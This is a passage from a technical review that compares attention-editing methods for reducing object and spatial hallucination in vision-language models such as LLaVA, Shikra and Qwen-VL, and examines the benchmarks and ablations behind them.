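For LLaVA, that is nearly half of the hallucinated objects, and no retraining was involved. The effect was smaller on the 13-billion-parameter version, where CHAIR-S fell from 44.0% to 33.0%. It was also smaller under nucleus sampling, at 58.2% to 43.4% for the 7-billion version. Liu and colleagues suggest that the edit moves better words up the ranking but leaves bad ones among the candidates, where a random draw can still pick them. (Their beam-search figures for MiniGPT-4 match the greedy figures for LLaVA in all four entries,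 which looks like a copying error.)

Gains on POPE were much smaller. LLaVA's accuracy with greedy decoding rose from 84.8% to 85.8% when each question stood alone, and from 85.7% to 87.5% when the questions formed one long conversation. The larger gain in the long conversation fits the theory, since the added text competes with the image for attention. On MMHal-Bench, PAI helped with object attributes, absent objects and overall descriptions, but not noticeably with comparisons or spatial relations.

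Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, grade descriptions of 50 photographs on a scale of 1 to 10. LLaVA's accuracy grade rose from 5.62 to 6.46 and its grade for detail from 5.24 to 5.36. Shikra's accuracy grade also rose, but its grade for detail fell from 5.25 to 5.05.

### Which part of PAI does the work

PAI's subtraction suppresses the prior, while its attention edit reallocates attention. The two edits rest on different hypotheses, so their combined result cannot show which is right. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between deleting a suspected prior, restoring lost evidence and reallocating attention, and predicts a different kind of failure for each. For example, suppressing the prior may remove a useful inference when an image is ambiguous.

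Liu and colleagues' ablations help to separate them by varying one component at a time. All scores below are CHAIR-S under greedy decoding.

| Setting | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MiniGPT-4 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 46.2% | 31.6% | 56.2% |
| Weak attention edit (α = 0.1), γ = 1.1 | 47.4% | 25.0% | 56.4% |
| Published α, γ = 1.1 | 24.6% | 21.2% | 37.2% |
| Published α, γ = 2.0 | 24.2% | 8.4% | 39.4% |
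| Published α, γ = 1.1, no layer rule | 20.6% | 22.3% | 56.4% |

For LLaVA and Shikra, the evidence suggests that the attention edit reduces hallucination. With the subtraction on and $\alpha$ at only 0.1, both models hallucinate about as much as they do unedited. Raising $\gamma$ from 1.1 to 2.0 makes the subtraction ten times stronger but barely changes the result. For MiniGPT-4, however, the stronger subtraction cuts CHAIR-S from 21.2% to 8.4%. Object F1 also drops, from 70.3% to 64.3%, so the model loses real objects as well. A run with the full attention edit and no subtraction would separate the two effects, but every edited run in these ablations uses the subtraction.

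Small differences in the table mean little, because the same setup can score about five points differently in the main results. MiniGPT-4 with the published settings scores 21.2% in the table and 26.3% in the main results, and Shikra's unedited score differs by the same amount.

That caution does not affect the most striking result, which came from Shikra. Editing every layer, without the layer rule, erased the whole gain and returned Shikra's CHAIR-S to 56.4%. On MiniGPT-4 the rule made almost no difference. On LLaVA, editing every layer lowered CHAIR-S a little further, to 20.6%, but F1 fell from 75.7% to 71.7%. If the example commands in the released code reflect what the rule selects, dropping the rule adds only the first few layers, and for Shikra these were enough to cancel the benefit. If the problem were simply too little attention on the image, editing those layers as well should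 not have had this effect.

A comparison in the appendix of the PAI paper raises a further difficulty for this view. Following an earlier method called Prompt Highlighter, Liu and colleagues added a constant of 1.0 to the logits of all visual tokens. In a row where visual tokens receive 10% of the attention, this would raise their share to 23%. Hallucination, as measured by CHAIR-S, rose from 46.2% to 52.8% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 44.0% to 46.6% on the 13-billion version, while PAI reduced it to 23.4% and 33.0%.

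Liu and colleagues conclude that scaling the original logits is better than treating the whole image uniformly. Their result leaves open whether PAI works because it gives the image a larger share of attention. Unlike a constant, the absolute-value rule also changes the balance between patches, and that could be the cause. Or the constant may have been too small, since PAI can raise the image's share much further when the visual logits are large. The test used only one value of the constant, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

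### VAF and the middle layers

In *ClearSight*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) also attribute hallucination to too little visual attention, but they locate the shortage elsewhere. PAI edits the attention row of the latest token, which need not attend to the image directly if the tokens of the request already carry the relevant visual information. Yin and colleagues therefore asked where the image affects the answer.

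They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 POPE questions and multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. The product estimates how much the connection matters to the prediction, so a large weight scores low if changing it would hardly affect the answer. The connections from the image to the words of the request mattered most in layers 8 to 15. In those same layers, the request attended much less to the image than to its own words or to the system prompt, a fixed text that precedes the image and so cannot carry any information about it.

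Yin and colleagues infer that the language prior dominates because too little visual information enters at this stage, and that the prior itself is not excessive. This is also their argument against contrastive decoding, which suppresses the prior and may damage the fluency and knowledge that depend on it. Their method, Visual Amplification Fusion (VAF), changes the logits in the rows of the request's tokens:

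$$z'_{j}=(1+\alpha)\,z_{j}\ \text{ for visual tokens},\qquad z'_{j}=(1-\beta)\,z_{j}\ \text{ for the system prompt}$$

VAF's defaults are $\alpha=0.15$ and $\beta=0.1$, much gentler than PAI's settings. A visual logit of 2 becomes 2.3, which increases its exponential by 35%. In each middle layer, it edits only the half of the heads with the highest visual share. As defined, the edit acts once, when the model processes the request before writing anything, and not at every new word.

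Like other edits that multiply logits, VAF could do the opposite of what its name suggests where negative logits carry most of the attention.

In the original tests, VAF improved on all three models. The POPE figures are averages over three image collections:

| POPE accuracy | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, unedited | 87.8% | 82.5% | 77.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VAF | 89.6% | 84.5% | 80.1% |
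| LLaVA-1.5-13B, unedited | 87.6% | 82.7% | 77.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, VAF | 90.1% | 85.2% | 80.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, unedited | 88.2% | 82.4% | 77.2% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, VAF | 90.0% | 84.9% | 80.4% |

The gains range from 1.8 to 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 to 1.6 for VCD in the same tests. On four parts of MME, a benchmark that also uses yes-or-no questions, the total score rose by about 4% on each model. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved on the existence, number and colour of objects, but its score for position did not change. PAI had no clear effect on spatial relations either, so extra attention to the image seems to help more with identifying objects than with judging how they are arranged.

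Caption scores give some support for leaving the language prior alone. NoCaps tests descriptions of objects that are rare in COCO, and its CIDEr score measures how closely a caption agrees with human-written ones. VCD lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 78.7 to 65.7, while VAF left it almost unchanged at 78.8. However, CIDEr does not count invented objects, and both hallucination benchmarks ask for one-word answers. The evidence that VAF reduces hallucination is therefore limited to short answers, where PAI did little, and does not cover the long descriptions where PAI had its largest effect.

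On POPE's random questions about COCO images, VAF reduced hallucination with amplification $\alpha$ up to 0.25, but performance declined at higher values. Yin and colleagues suspect that too much weight on visual features disrupts their integration with the text. Editing all the heads in the middle layers instead of the selected half barely changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE score (89.9 versus 89.8) but lowered its CIDEr score on NoCaps from 78.8 to 76.4.

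## The view that attention is too sharp or too flat: changing the temperature

Raising the share of attention on the image helps only if the extra attention goes to useful patches. Chen and colleagues argue that the distribution of attention within the image matters more than its total. Sharpening should help when the model already ranks the right patches highest, because it takes weight from the rest, while flattening should help when the wrong patches rank highest, because it gives others more influence. Attention temperature controls how sharp or flat the distribution is, and adjusting it requires no outside information about where the objects are.

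Most of the evidence comes from WhatsUp, a benchmark of questions about where one object is relative to another. In its Controlled A subset, each picture shows a large object and a small one, such as a table and a cup, against a clean background. Controlled B shows two small objects, such as a book and a plate. The other four subsets use everyday photographs from COCO and Visual Genome, with one or two objects per question. A typical question asks where a beer bottle is relative to an armchair and lists four or six possible answers.

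### More attention in the same proportions

Chen and colleagues first suspected that spatial errors came from too little attention to the image. To test this, they added a constant to the logits of all visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5, which raises the visual share and leaves the proportions between patches alone. Accuracy fell on both controlled subsets:

| Factor on the visual weights | Controlled A | Controlled B |
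|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (unedited) | 60.3% | 73.1% |
| 1.2 | 59.1% | 71.6% |
| 1.5 | 58.2% | 70.9% |
| 2.0 | 56.7% | 70.9% |

The largest factor lowered the score on Controlled A by 3.6 points, or at most about 15 answers, since each subset has around 400 questions. The drop is small, but no setting showed a benefit. This agrees with the PAI paper, where the constant increased hallucination in captions.

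### Attention on the right objects

If location matters more than quantity, attention should fall on the relevant objects more often when the answer is correct. Chen and colleagues used YOLO, an object detector, to draw boxes around the objects in each question. They marked every patch as inside or outside a box and measured how closely this map matched the model's attention over the image.

They then measured how well the match separated correct answers from incorrect ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a better match than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On Controlled A, it was 0.52 in the first layer, rose to 0.948 in layer 17 and stayed above 0.9 until layer 26. The early layers give the image the most attention, but the location of that attention is a poor predictor of whether the answer is correct.

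The total attention on the image was a weaker predictor of correctness. In layer 17, the probability that the model assigned to its own answer predicted correctness better than either the total attention or the highest weight on any single patch. The highest weight was a better predictor than the total, which again suggests that concentration on particular patches is more informative than the overall amount.

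An AUROC of 0.948 is high, but it doesn't establish that misplaced attention caused the errors. LLaVA-1.5 is much better at "left" and "right" than at "on" and "under", and pictures of these relations look different. For example, two objects side by side occupy different patches than a cup on a table does. The match could therefore predict correct answers partly because it reflects the type of picture. Computing the AUROC separately for each relation would remove this problem. The match was less predictive on some other subsets, which Chen and colleagues attribute largely to the detector missing objects, mislabelling them or drawing poor boxes.

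### ScalingVis: one coefficient for every question

ScalingVis multiplies all visual logits by a fixed coefficient $m$ in every head of every layer. It edits only the row of the last input token, from which the model predicts the start of its answer. Because the answers are single words, this row largely determines the result.

Chen and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0, which correspond to attention temperatures from 2 down to 0.5 within the image. They used a small validation sample to pick the best coefficient for each subset. On the controlled subsets, a coefficient below one was best in three of four cases, counting LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 separately. On the everyday photographs, a coefficient above one was best in every case.

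They attribute the difference to how familiar the pictures are to the model. LLaVA's training included COCO photographs, so its attention on such pictures is usually about right and only needs sharpening. The controlled pictures are less familiar, and flattening spreads attention over more of the scene. Results for individual relations partly fit this explanation. A higher coefficient improved answers about "left" and "right", which are common in LLaVA's training text, while a lower one improved answers about the other relations.

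Attention maps from layer 17 show that the focus moves to new places after flattening but stays in the same place after sharpening. Changing the temperature cannot change which patch ranks highest in an attention row, so the movement must come from the edits to earlier layers. Those edits change the vector that layer 17 receives for the last token, and therefore the query.

However, ScalingVis also changes the visual share, so it does not isolate the effect of attention's shape. If the patches with the most attention have positive logits, a coefficient of 0.5 lowers that share. The test that added a constant only raised the share, and accuracy fell as the share rose. Flattening may therefore help on the controlled pictures partly because it gives the image less attention. Adding a negative constant would test this.

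### AdaptVis: sharpen or flatten according to confidence

Some questions benefit from sharpening attention and others from flattening it, so Chen and colleagues looked for a signal to help choose between the two. The probability of the model's answer, which they call its confidence $C$, worked better than the entropy of the attention weights. The entropy depended mostly on the image. Attention was more concentrated in the controlled images, probably because they contain fewer objects.

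AdaptVis compares that probability with a threshold $\theta$ and multiplies each visual logit by one of two coefficients:

$$z'_j=\begin{cases}m_1 z_j & \text{if } C<\theta\\ m_2 z_j & \text{if } C>\theta\end{cases}\qquad\text{with } m_1<1<m_2$$

In one AdaptVis example, the model says a book is to the left of a candle when it is behind it. The probability of "left" is only 0.27, so AdaptVis flattens the attention. The rule needs an initial answer to assess, which implies a second pass through the model, though this pass is short when the answer is a single word.

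Research on a text model offers some independent support for flattening attention when the input is unreliable. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) gave Llama2-7B science questions preceded by worked examples, some with wrong answers. The best attention temperature rose as more of the examples were wrong.

For each WhatsUp subset, Chen and colleagues tuned both AdaptVis coefficients and the threshold on a random 20% of the questions. They searched thresholds from 0.2 to 0.55 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 0.3 to 0.65 for LLaVA-1.6, which tends to be more confident. The table gives accuracy on the remaining questions.

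| Subset | LLaVA-1.5, unedited | ScalingVis | AdaptVis | LLaVA-1.6, unedited | ScalingVis | AdaptVis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled A | 60.3% | 64.5% | 84.9% | 48.2% | 97.0% | 98.2% |
| Controlled B | 73.1% | 75.2% | 83.8% | 63.0% | 73.4% | 73.4% |
| COCO, one object | 53.0% | 53.6% | 53.6% | 59.7% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| COCO, two objects | 58.2% | 59.4% | 59.9% | 41.8% | 47.7% | 47.7% |
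| Visual Genome, one object | 35.9% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 31.6% | 38.2% | 35.2% |
| Visual Genome, two objects | 40.8% | 48.1% | 48.1% | 7.3% | 14.6% | 17.2% |

The gain of "up to 50" points reported in the abstract comes from LLaVA-1.6 on Controlled A. A fixed coefficient (ScalingVis) accounts for 48.8 of those points, so the confidence rule adds almost nothing. The rule matters much more for LLaVA-1.5, where it adds 20.4 points to ScalingVis on Controlled A and 8.6 on Controlled B. On the everyday photographs, it rarely improves on a fixed coefficient and in one case does worse.

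Chen and colleagues also tested VSR, a set of 1,223 images with true or false captions, which they turned into questions. AdaptVis raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 62.4% to 65.0% and its F1 from 51.3% to 62.5%. For LLaVA-1.6, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 62.7% and F1 from 29.4% to 39.3%. F1 rose far more than accuracy on both models, which suggests that the edit also changed how often the models gave each of the two answers.

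A similar shift may explain part of the gain on WhatsUp. Among the Visual Genome questions about two objects, 137 of 291 have the answer "right", so a program that always gave that answer would score about 47%. With AdaptVis, LLaVA-1.5 scores 48.1% and LLaVA-1.6 only 17.2%. An edit could raise the score on this subset just by making the model say "left" or "right" more often, without reading the picture any better.

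Controlled A is harder to explain in this way, because its answers are spread fairly evenly. It also shows the same two objects in all four arrangements, so a model with a fixed preference for some answers cannot get a whole set right. Unedited LLaVA-1.5 got no complete set right, and AdaptVis raised this to 30.3%. These set scores need some caution, though. LLaVA-1.6 got 98.2% of its answers right, so its errors could spoil at most about 7% of complete sets, but its reported set accuracy is only 57.0%. Sets that lost a picture to the validation sample may have been counted as failures.

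The largest gains also depend heavily on tuning. When Chen and colleagues used the same setting for four of the subsets, with coefficients of 0.5 and 1.2 and a threshold of 0.3, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on Controlled A stayed at 60.3%, losing the earlier 24.6-point gain. Accuracy still improved by 3.4 points on Controlled B and by about one point or less on the two COCO subsets. Chen and colleagues present this as evidence that AdaptVis generalises, but they acknowledge that the best values vary with the data and the prompt, and that needing a validation set limits the method's use. Someone with mixed questions and no labelled examples should expect gains closer to these than to 24.6 points.

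### AdaptVis on newer models

In *INTCORT*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026) reran AdaptVis on six models to compare it with their own method. They used the six WhatsUp subsets and the spatial questions from the CV-Bench benchmark. The LLaVA-NeXT row repeats part of the original study, since LLaVA-NeXT is another name for LLaVA-1.6.

| Model | Controlled A, unedited → AdaptVis | Visual Genome, two objects | Mean change over all seven tests |
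|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 51.5% → 97.3% | 10.3% → 13.3% | +11.3 points |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 64.2% → 65.0% | 36.1% → 46.4% | +4.3 points |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 97.9% → 97.6% | 57.5% → 67.1% | +1.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.5% → 95.5% | 58.4% → 59.7% | +0.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.4% → 99.4% | 76.4% → 77.7% | +0.5 points |
| Molmo-7B | 69.3% → 69.9% | 61.4% → 62.2% | +0.4 points |

The large gain on Controlled A therefore reproduces only on the model where it first appeared. Three of the Qwen models already answer nearly every question in that subset correctly, which leaves little room for any edit to improve them. That can't be the whole explanation, because Molmo starts at 69.3% and gains only 0.6 points.

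Sun and colleagues had a stake in the comparison, since AdaptVis was the strongest competitor to their own method, INTCORT. INTCORT does not change attention. It asks the model the same question about flipped copies of the image and again with the two objects swapped, translates the answers back to fit the original image and question, and combines them according to their probabilities. On the Visual Genome questions about two objects, this raised Molmo from 61.4% to 76.4% and Qwen3-VL from 76.4% to 83.7%. Both models could therefore do better on these questions than they did with AdaptVis.

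In one INTCORT test, Qwen2-VL got 141 questions wrong, and for 130 of them (92%) at least one of the three altered versions produced the right relation. Three extra attempts at a question with few options will sometimes succeed by luck, but this rate is high enough to suggest that the model often had the information it needed even when it answered wrongly. Combining INTCORT with AdaptVis also raised LLaVA-NeXT's score on Controlled B to 84.0%, compared with 77.7% for AdaptVis alone and 64.9% for INTCORT alone.

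### A temperature for each head

AdaptVis treats all heads alike, although only some of them may matter for a given task. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses to count. They made pairs of images with different numbers of black dots, copied one head's output from the model's run on one image into its run on the other, and measured how much this changed the score of the correct number. Of the 784 heads, 43 had an effect above their threshold.

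Some of these heads, mostly in layers 18 to 24, take information from the image and turn it into something like a number. Others, in later layers, pay little attention to the image and collect what earlier layers have already worked out. Che and colleagues sharpen both kinds by multiplying all the attention logits in head $h$ by

$$m_h=\alpha\,\gamma_h$$

where $\gamma_h$ is the head's importance score and $\alpha$ is a constant that they set to 1.2. This is a temperature of $1/m_h$ on the whole row, so unlike AdaptVis it also sharpens attention to text. In the late heads, which attend mostly to text, that is where most of the effect must be.

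As printed, the formula would do the opposite of what they intend. The highest importance score listed is 0.801, which gives $m_h=0.96$ and makes attention slightly flatter than in the unedited head. A head with a score of 0.154 would get $m_h=0.18$, which is a temperature above 5. They also state that $\alpha=1$ leaves attention unmodified, but this holds only if $\gamma_h=1$. The code presumably rescales the scores.

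The measured effect was tiny. Che and colleagues applied the temperatures to a model that they had already fine-tuned on 8,000 synthetic counting images, and averaged its scores on three general tests of visual reasoning:

| α | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (no temperature edit) | 59.45% |
| 1.1 | 59.39% |
| 1.2 | 59.55% |
| 1.3 | 59.46% |

The best setting gained 0.1 points, which is too little to distinguish from noise. On counting, the full method improved accuracy from 82.3% to 84.8% on generated pictures of objects such as cats and cars, and from 63.3% to 64.2% on PixMo-Count. These results seem to also include an edit that rescales the outputs of the important heads, since the general scores in the same row exactly match those of the combined version. Che and colleagues call the temperature edit training-free, but these experiments measure only what it adds after training.

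Another counting study found little benefit on this family of models. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) tried several ways of moving Qwen 2.5's attention towards the objects without changing the temperature, and nearly all of them left accuracy close to the unedited model's, which was about 20%.

### Little evidence on invented objects

None of the experiments with AdaptVis or head temperatures measured invented objects in captions. In WhatsUp, each question names one or two objects that are in the picture, and the listed answers are all positions, so the model cannot answer with an invented object. A wrong spatial relation is still a hallucination in the broad sense, but an edit that corrects it may have no effect on invented objects.

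AdaptVis would also need changes to work on captions. It makes one decision for a one-word answer, whereas a description has hundreds of words, each with its own probability. A low probability may just mean that several words would fit, such as "sofa" and "couch", so it is a less reliable sign that attention is in the wrong place.

No published test seems to isolate the effect of attention temperature on CHAIR, POPE or AMBER. Sun and colleagues argue that attention edits may damage a model's other abilities, but they checked only INTCORT on POPE, not AdaptVis. The closest evidence for sharpening comes from VAF, which edits the middle layers. Its default setting amounts to a temperature of 0.87 within the image. However, VAF also changes the share of attention given to the image and reduces attention to the system prompt, so its gains on POPE could have other causes.

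The closest test of flattening is CAAC, from *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (2025). It evens out attention across the visual tokens and reduces hallucination on CHAIR, AMBER and POPE, especially in long texts. But CAAC also strengthens attention to the image depending on the model's confidence, so the overall result doesn't isolate the effect of flattening.

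*ConsensusDrop* (2026) varied a temperature and measured POPE, but it used the temperature to help choose which visual tokens to discard to save computation. The temperature sharpens or flattens the scores that rank the tokens by importance. Settings of 0.7 and 1.3 changed POPE results by at most 1.8%, and flatter scores gave slightly better results.

Sharpening could make captions worse. In *Hallucinatory Image Tokens*, a model described an apple and an orange that were not in the picture. Three of the most-attended patches lay on a papaya, and blanking out only those three removed both from the description. A lower temperature would normally give such patches more weight. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) also found that in layers 20 to 27, attention concentrates on specific regions for both real and invented objects. If so, sharpening would strengthen the papaya's influence on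 the word "orange" much as it strengthens a real chair's influence on the word "chair".

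## The view that attention falls on the wrong patches, heads or layers

An attention temperature changes the weights of all patches by the same rule, whether the patches are relevant or misleading. Selective edits target particular patches, heads or layers, so each edit needs a rule for choosing its targets without knowing what the picture shows. The published rules conflict, and one method appears to strengthen what another removes.

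### Patches that draw attention in any picture

Woo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, gave blank or irrelevant images to LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, an open model that condenses the image into 32 tokens. Both models still concentrated their attention on a few visual tokens, which Woo and colleagues call blind tokens. With ordinary pictures, setting the blind tokens to zero hardly changed the models' answers to yes-or-no questions, while setting all the others to zero often left "yes" and "no" about equally likely. The comparison is lopsided because the blind tokens are a minority, and deleting most of an image should do more damage than deleting a small part.

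AvisC looks for blind tokens at every decoding step. It ranks the layers by how much attention they give the image and selects from the top until the chosen layers account for half of all image attention. Attention to the image is concentrated in the early layers in LLaVA-1.5 and grows towards the later ones in InstructBLIP. AvisC then averages each visual token's attention weight over the heads of the chosen layers, and counts a token as blind if its average is more than one standard deviation above the mean across visual tokens.

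AvisC doesn't edit the attention weights. It runs the model a second time with every non-blind token set to zero, and combines the two sets of output scores:

$$s=(1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{full image}}-\alpha\,s_{\text{blind tokens only}}$$

The method lowers a word's score if the blind tokens alone would support it, with $\alpha=2.5$ for LLaVA-1.5. This is contrastive decoding that uses attention to determine how to degrade the image.

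On the random version of POPE with COCO images, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 88.7% for InstructBLIP and from 84.5% to 87.9% for LLaVA-1.5. On the adversarial version, InstructBLIP gained 8.4 points and LLaVA-1.5 only 0.4. In AMBER descriptions of at most 64 tokens, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR score fell from 7.95% to 6.25%, and its coverage rose by about two points.

An ablation casts some doubt on the explanation. Woo and colleagues tried other ways of disabling the non-blind tokens in the second run. Masking them is arguably the cleanest, since it leaves only the blind tokens, but on LLaVA-1.5 it gave an accuracy of 84.8%, practically the same as the unedited model. Replacing them with noise gave 88.5%. The benefit on this model therefore seems to depend on the corrupted patches that remain in the second run, which makes AvisC look a lot like VCD. On InstructBLIP, masking worked as well as any other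 method.

CAAC, from *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, uses a blank image to measure the bias and then corrects the attention weights directly. Before normal use, it gives the model a meaningless picture with a question such as "What is this?" and records the weight $b_j$ that each head gives to each patch. For a real picture, it blends the original weights with corrected ones:

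$$a'_j=(1-\beta)\,a_j+\beta\,\frac{\bar b}{b_j}\,a_j$$

Here $\bar b$ is the mean of the recorded weights, and $\beta$ is 0.7 for LLaVA-1.5. Suppose a head gives three patches weights of 0.08, 0.01 and 0.01 on the blank image, and 0.08, 0.03 and 0.01 on a photograph. The edit changes the photograph's weights to 0.047, 0.079 and 0.026. The second patch now has the largest weight because its original weight on the photograph was three times its weight on the blank image. Changing the temperature cannot do this because it preserves the ranking of the patches.

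The equation above follows the description in the CAAC paper. The paper's printed formula replaces $\bar b$, incorrectly it seems, with the sum of the $b_j$ divided by the sum of their inverses. This factor makes the corrected part almost vanish. In the example, every patch would keep roughly a third of its weight and the proportions would barely change, so the code presumably uses the mean, $\bar b$.

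CAAC applies this step only in the first ten layers, because using it in all of them led to incoherent or truncated text. On InstructBLIP, the step alone reduced hallucination and raised recall, but it worked better with the method's other half, confidence-based rescaling. Together, they lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 55.2% to 39.2% while recall stayed at 74%, in captions about a fifth shorter. In the same tests, which allowed up to 512 tokens, AvisC raised CHAIR-S to 60.4% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 55.6% to 71.0% on InstructBLIP.

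VAR, a 2025 method by Kang and colleagues, identifies visual sinks by their hidden states. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a sink's hidden state has extreme values in entries 1415 and 2533. VAR edits only heads that focus on the image, and it first excludes any that give the image less than 20% of their attention. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) adopt the same threshold in *Beyond the Sink Token*. In the remaining heads, VAR moves attention from the sinks to other patches. The image's total share of attention stays the same, so this kind of edit comes closer than most to testing whether the location of attention matters.

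### Three names for overlapping sets of patches

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, add another definition using the logit lens, which converts a token's hidden state at any layer into the vocabulary word it most resembles. For a patch showing a phone, the lens produces nonsense words in early layers and "phone" after layer 20. For certain background patches, one unrelated word, such as "kwiet", dominates throughout the layers. Chen and colleagues call these inert tokens. They make up about 1% of the visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5, but three quarters of them are among the 5% that receive the most attention.

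| Name | How the method recognises them | Share in the background |
|---|---|---|
| Blind tokens (AvisC) | Attention more than one standard deviation above the mean | 70% |
| Visual sinks (VAR) | Extreme values in two entries of the hidden state | 79% |
| Inert tokens | The same unrelated words across layers | 79% |
| Random patches | | 69% |

Chen and colleagues argue that blind tokens are a different phenomenon from the other two. As evidence they give the Jaccard distance, which is zero for identical sets and one for sets with nothing in common. It is 0.83 between inert and blind tokens and 0.89 between visual sinks and blind tokens. But their own second measure suggests otherwise. Only 9% of inert tokens and 29% of visual sinks are missing from the blind set. Both measures can be right if the blind set is about five times as large as either of the others. In that case AvisC catches most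 of the sinks, along with a lot of ordinary patches, which would also explain why blind tokens are hardly more common in the background than random ones. (The background count includes fewer blind tokens than inert ones, which fits this reading only if it covers fewer images for the blind tokens.)

Inert tokens and visual sinks also overlap, though 43% of inert tokens are not sinks by VAR's rule. In one image, two of the five patches that persistently drew attention lacked the extreme values that VAR's rule requires, so VAR would not have changed their attention weights.

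### Choosing heads by agreement or by dependence on the image

Heads differ in how they use the image, so an edit that treats them alike may strengthen the wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues compared the attention maps of individual heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B. When the model wrote "bus" for a picture with a bus, the heads attended to the same place, where the bus was. When it hallucinated "people", different heads attended to different objects. The researchers suspect that the model then blends features of several objects into one word. Their evidence that the heads diverge is a set of example maps, not a measurement across the dataset.

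Their edit, usually called Devils after the paper's title, combines the heads. For the latest token's row, it adds the same bonus to a patch's logit in every head $h$ of a layer:

$$z_j^{\prime(h)}=z_j^{(h)}+\frac{\alpha}{H}\sum_{g=1}^{H}\bigl|z_j^{(g)}\bigr|$$

$H$ is the number of heads, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 for LLaVA-1.5. The bonus is meant to be large only for patches on which the heads agree. An average measures agreement imperfectly, since a logit of 32 in one head and zero in the other 31 produces the same bonus as a logit of 1 in all 32. As in PAI, the absolute value also gives large bonuses to patches with strongly negative logits. Because the bonus depends on the other heads, it can change the order of patches within a head, which PAI's rule cannot do at its published settings.

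The edit works well on captions all the same. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR-S fell from 53.0% to 25.0% and CHAIR-I from 15.6% to 6.7%, with object F1 almost level at 76.1%. To find out whether combining the heads matters, Jiang and colleagues ran PAI's attention rule in the same layers, without PAI's subtraction of text-only scores:

| CHAIR-S | Unedited | PAI's attention rule alone | Devils |
|---|---|---|---|
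| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.0% | 26.6% | 25.0% |
| Shikra | 57.6% | 45.8% | 23.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8% | 30.2% | 21.4% |

The PAI paper's ablations did not include this run. On LLaVA-1.5, the attention edit alone accounts for nearly all of PAI's effect, and combining the heads adds little. On MiniGPT-4, PAI's edit does almost nothing by itself. The combined version does much better on MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, perhaps because the heads offset each other's errors. It may also be a stronger edit, since the two rules need not raise the visual share by the same amount. Shikra's F1 fell from 75.3% to 72.7% under Devils, which fits this second explanation.

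*Cracking the Code of Hallucination in LVLMs with Vision-aware Head Divergence* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Vision-aware Head Reinforcement (VHR), which selects attention heads by how much their output changes when the image is removed. At the first generation step, VHR runs the model with and without the image and measures the Euclidean distance between each head's two outputs. A few heads have a large distance because their output grows sharply without the image, so VHR excludes a head if its distance and the size of its text-only output are both more than one standard deviation above the layer's average. It then doubles the output of the top half of the heads by distance in each chosen layer, and keeps the same heads for the rest of the description.

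Doubling a head's output does not change its attention weights, so the visual share stays the same and the head's text and image averages both double. Other heads lose influence because the model normalises the combined result before the next computation, so only its direction matters. He et al. prove that the doubling turns this direction towards the chosen head's contribution.

On LLaVA-1.5, VHR reduced CHAIR-S from 49.7% to 33.3% and CHAIR-I from 14.3% to 9.7%, while shortening captions by only two words on average. Scaling the output of the same kind of heads down to a fifth raised CHAIR-S to 63.3%. An effect in both directions is good evidence that these heads help keep descriptions accurate.

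The two papers with the most explicit rules for choosing heads differ on whether the same heads work for every picture. When He and colleagues chose heads from a single example and used them throughout, CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5 rose from 33.3% to 44.7%. Chen and colleagues' method, HAVAE, also uses a fixed selection, but it reduces CHAIR-S from 48.2% to 18.2%. Their selection averages over many pictures, and ten worked nearly as well as 500, so the problem with using a single example may be that one picture is too few.

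HAVAE ranks heads by how much attention they give to patches that are not inert, averaged over words for real objects, and strengthens image attention in the top 450. Ranking by attention to all patches, including inert ones, lowered CHAIR-S further, to 7.8%, but F1 fell from 76.7% to 65.8% because the model mostly stopped mentioning objects. A head's total attention to the image is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness, since much of that attention may go to sinks.

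### Why one method removes sinks and another strengthens them

VAR is based on the assumption that attention on visual sinks is wasted. Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes*, report that more sinks in the first two layers are associated with fewer hallucinations, and their method, EVAS, makes these sinks denser. Most of the apparent contradiction comes from different definitions of a sink.

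EVAS counts a patch as a sink in a head if its average attention weight exceeds a threshold, set at 0.0015 in the main analysis. A token that spread all its attention evenly over LLaVA-1.5's 576 patches would give each one 0.0017, so a patch can qualify as a sink while receiving less than an even share. A head is "dense" if at least 15% of its patches (87 or more) qualify. Because the weights in a row sum to one, hundreds of patches cannot each receive a large share of the attention. The densest head gives the image a lot of attention and spreads it widely.

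That is nearly the opposite of what VAR means by a sink. Zhang and colleagues accordingly reason that when sinks are sparse, the model concentrates too heavily on a few elements, whereas a dense pattern preserves a view of the whole picture. EVAS acts in the first or second layer, while the sinks that VAR targets appear in the middle and deep layers. Both methods nevertheless take attention away from a few dominant patches.

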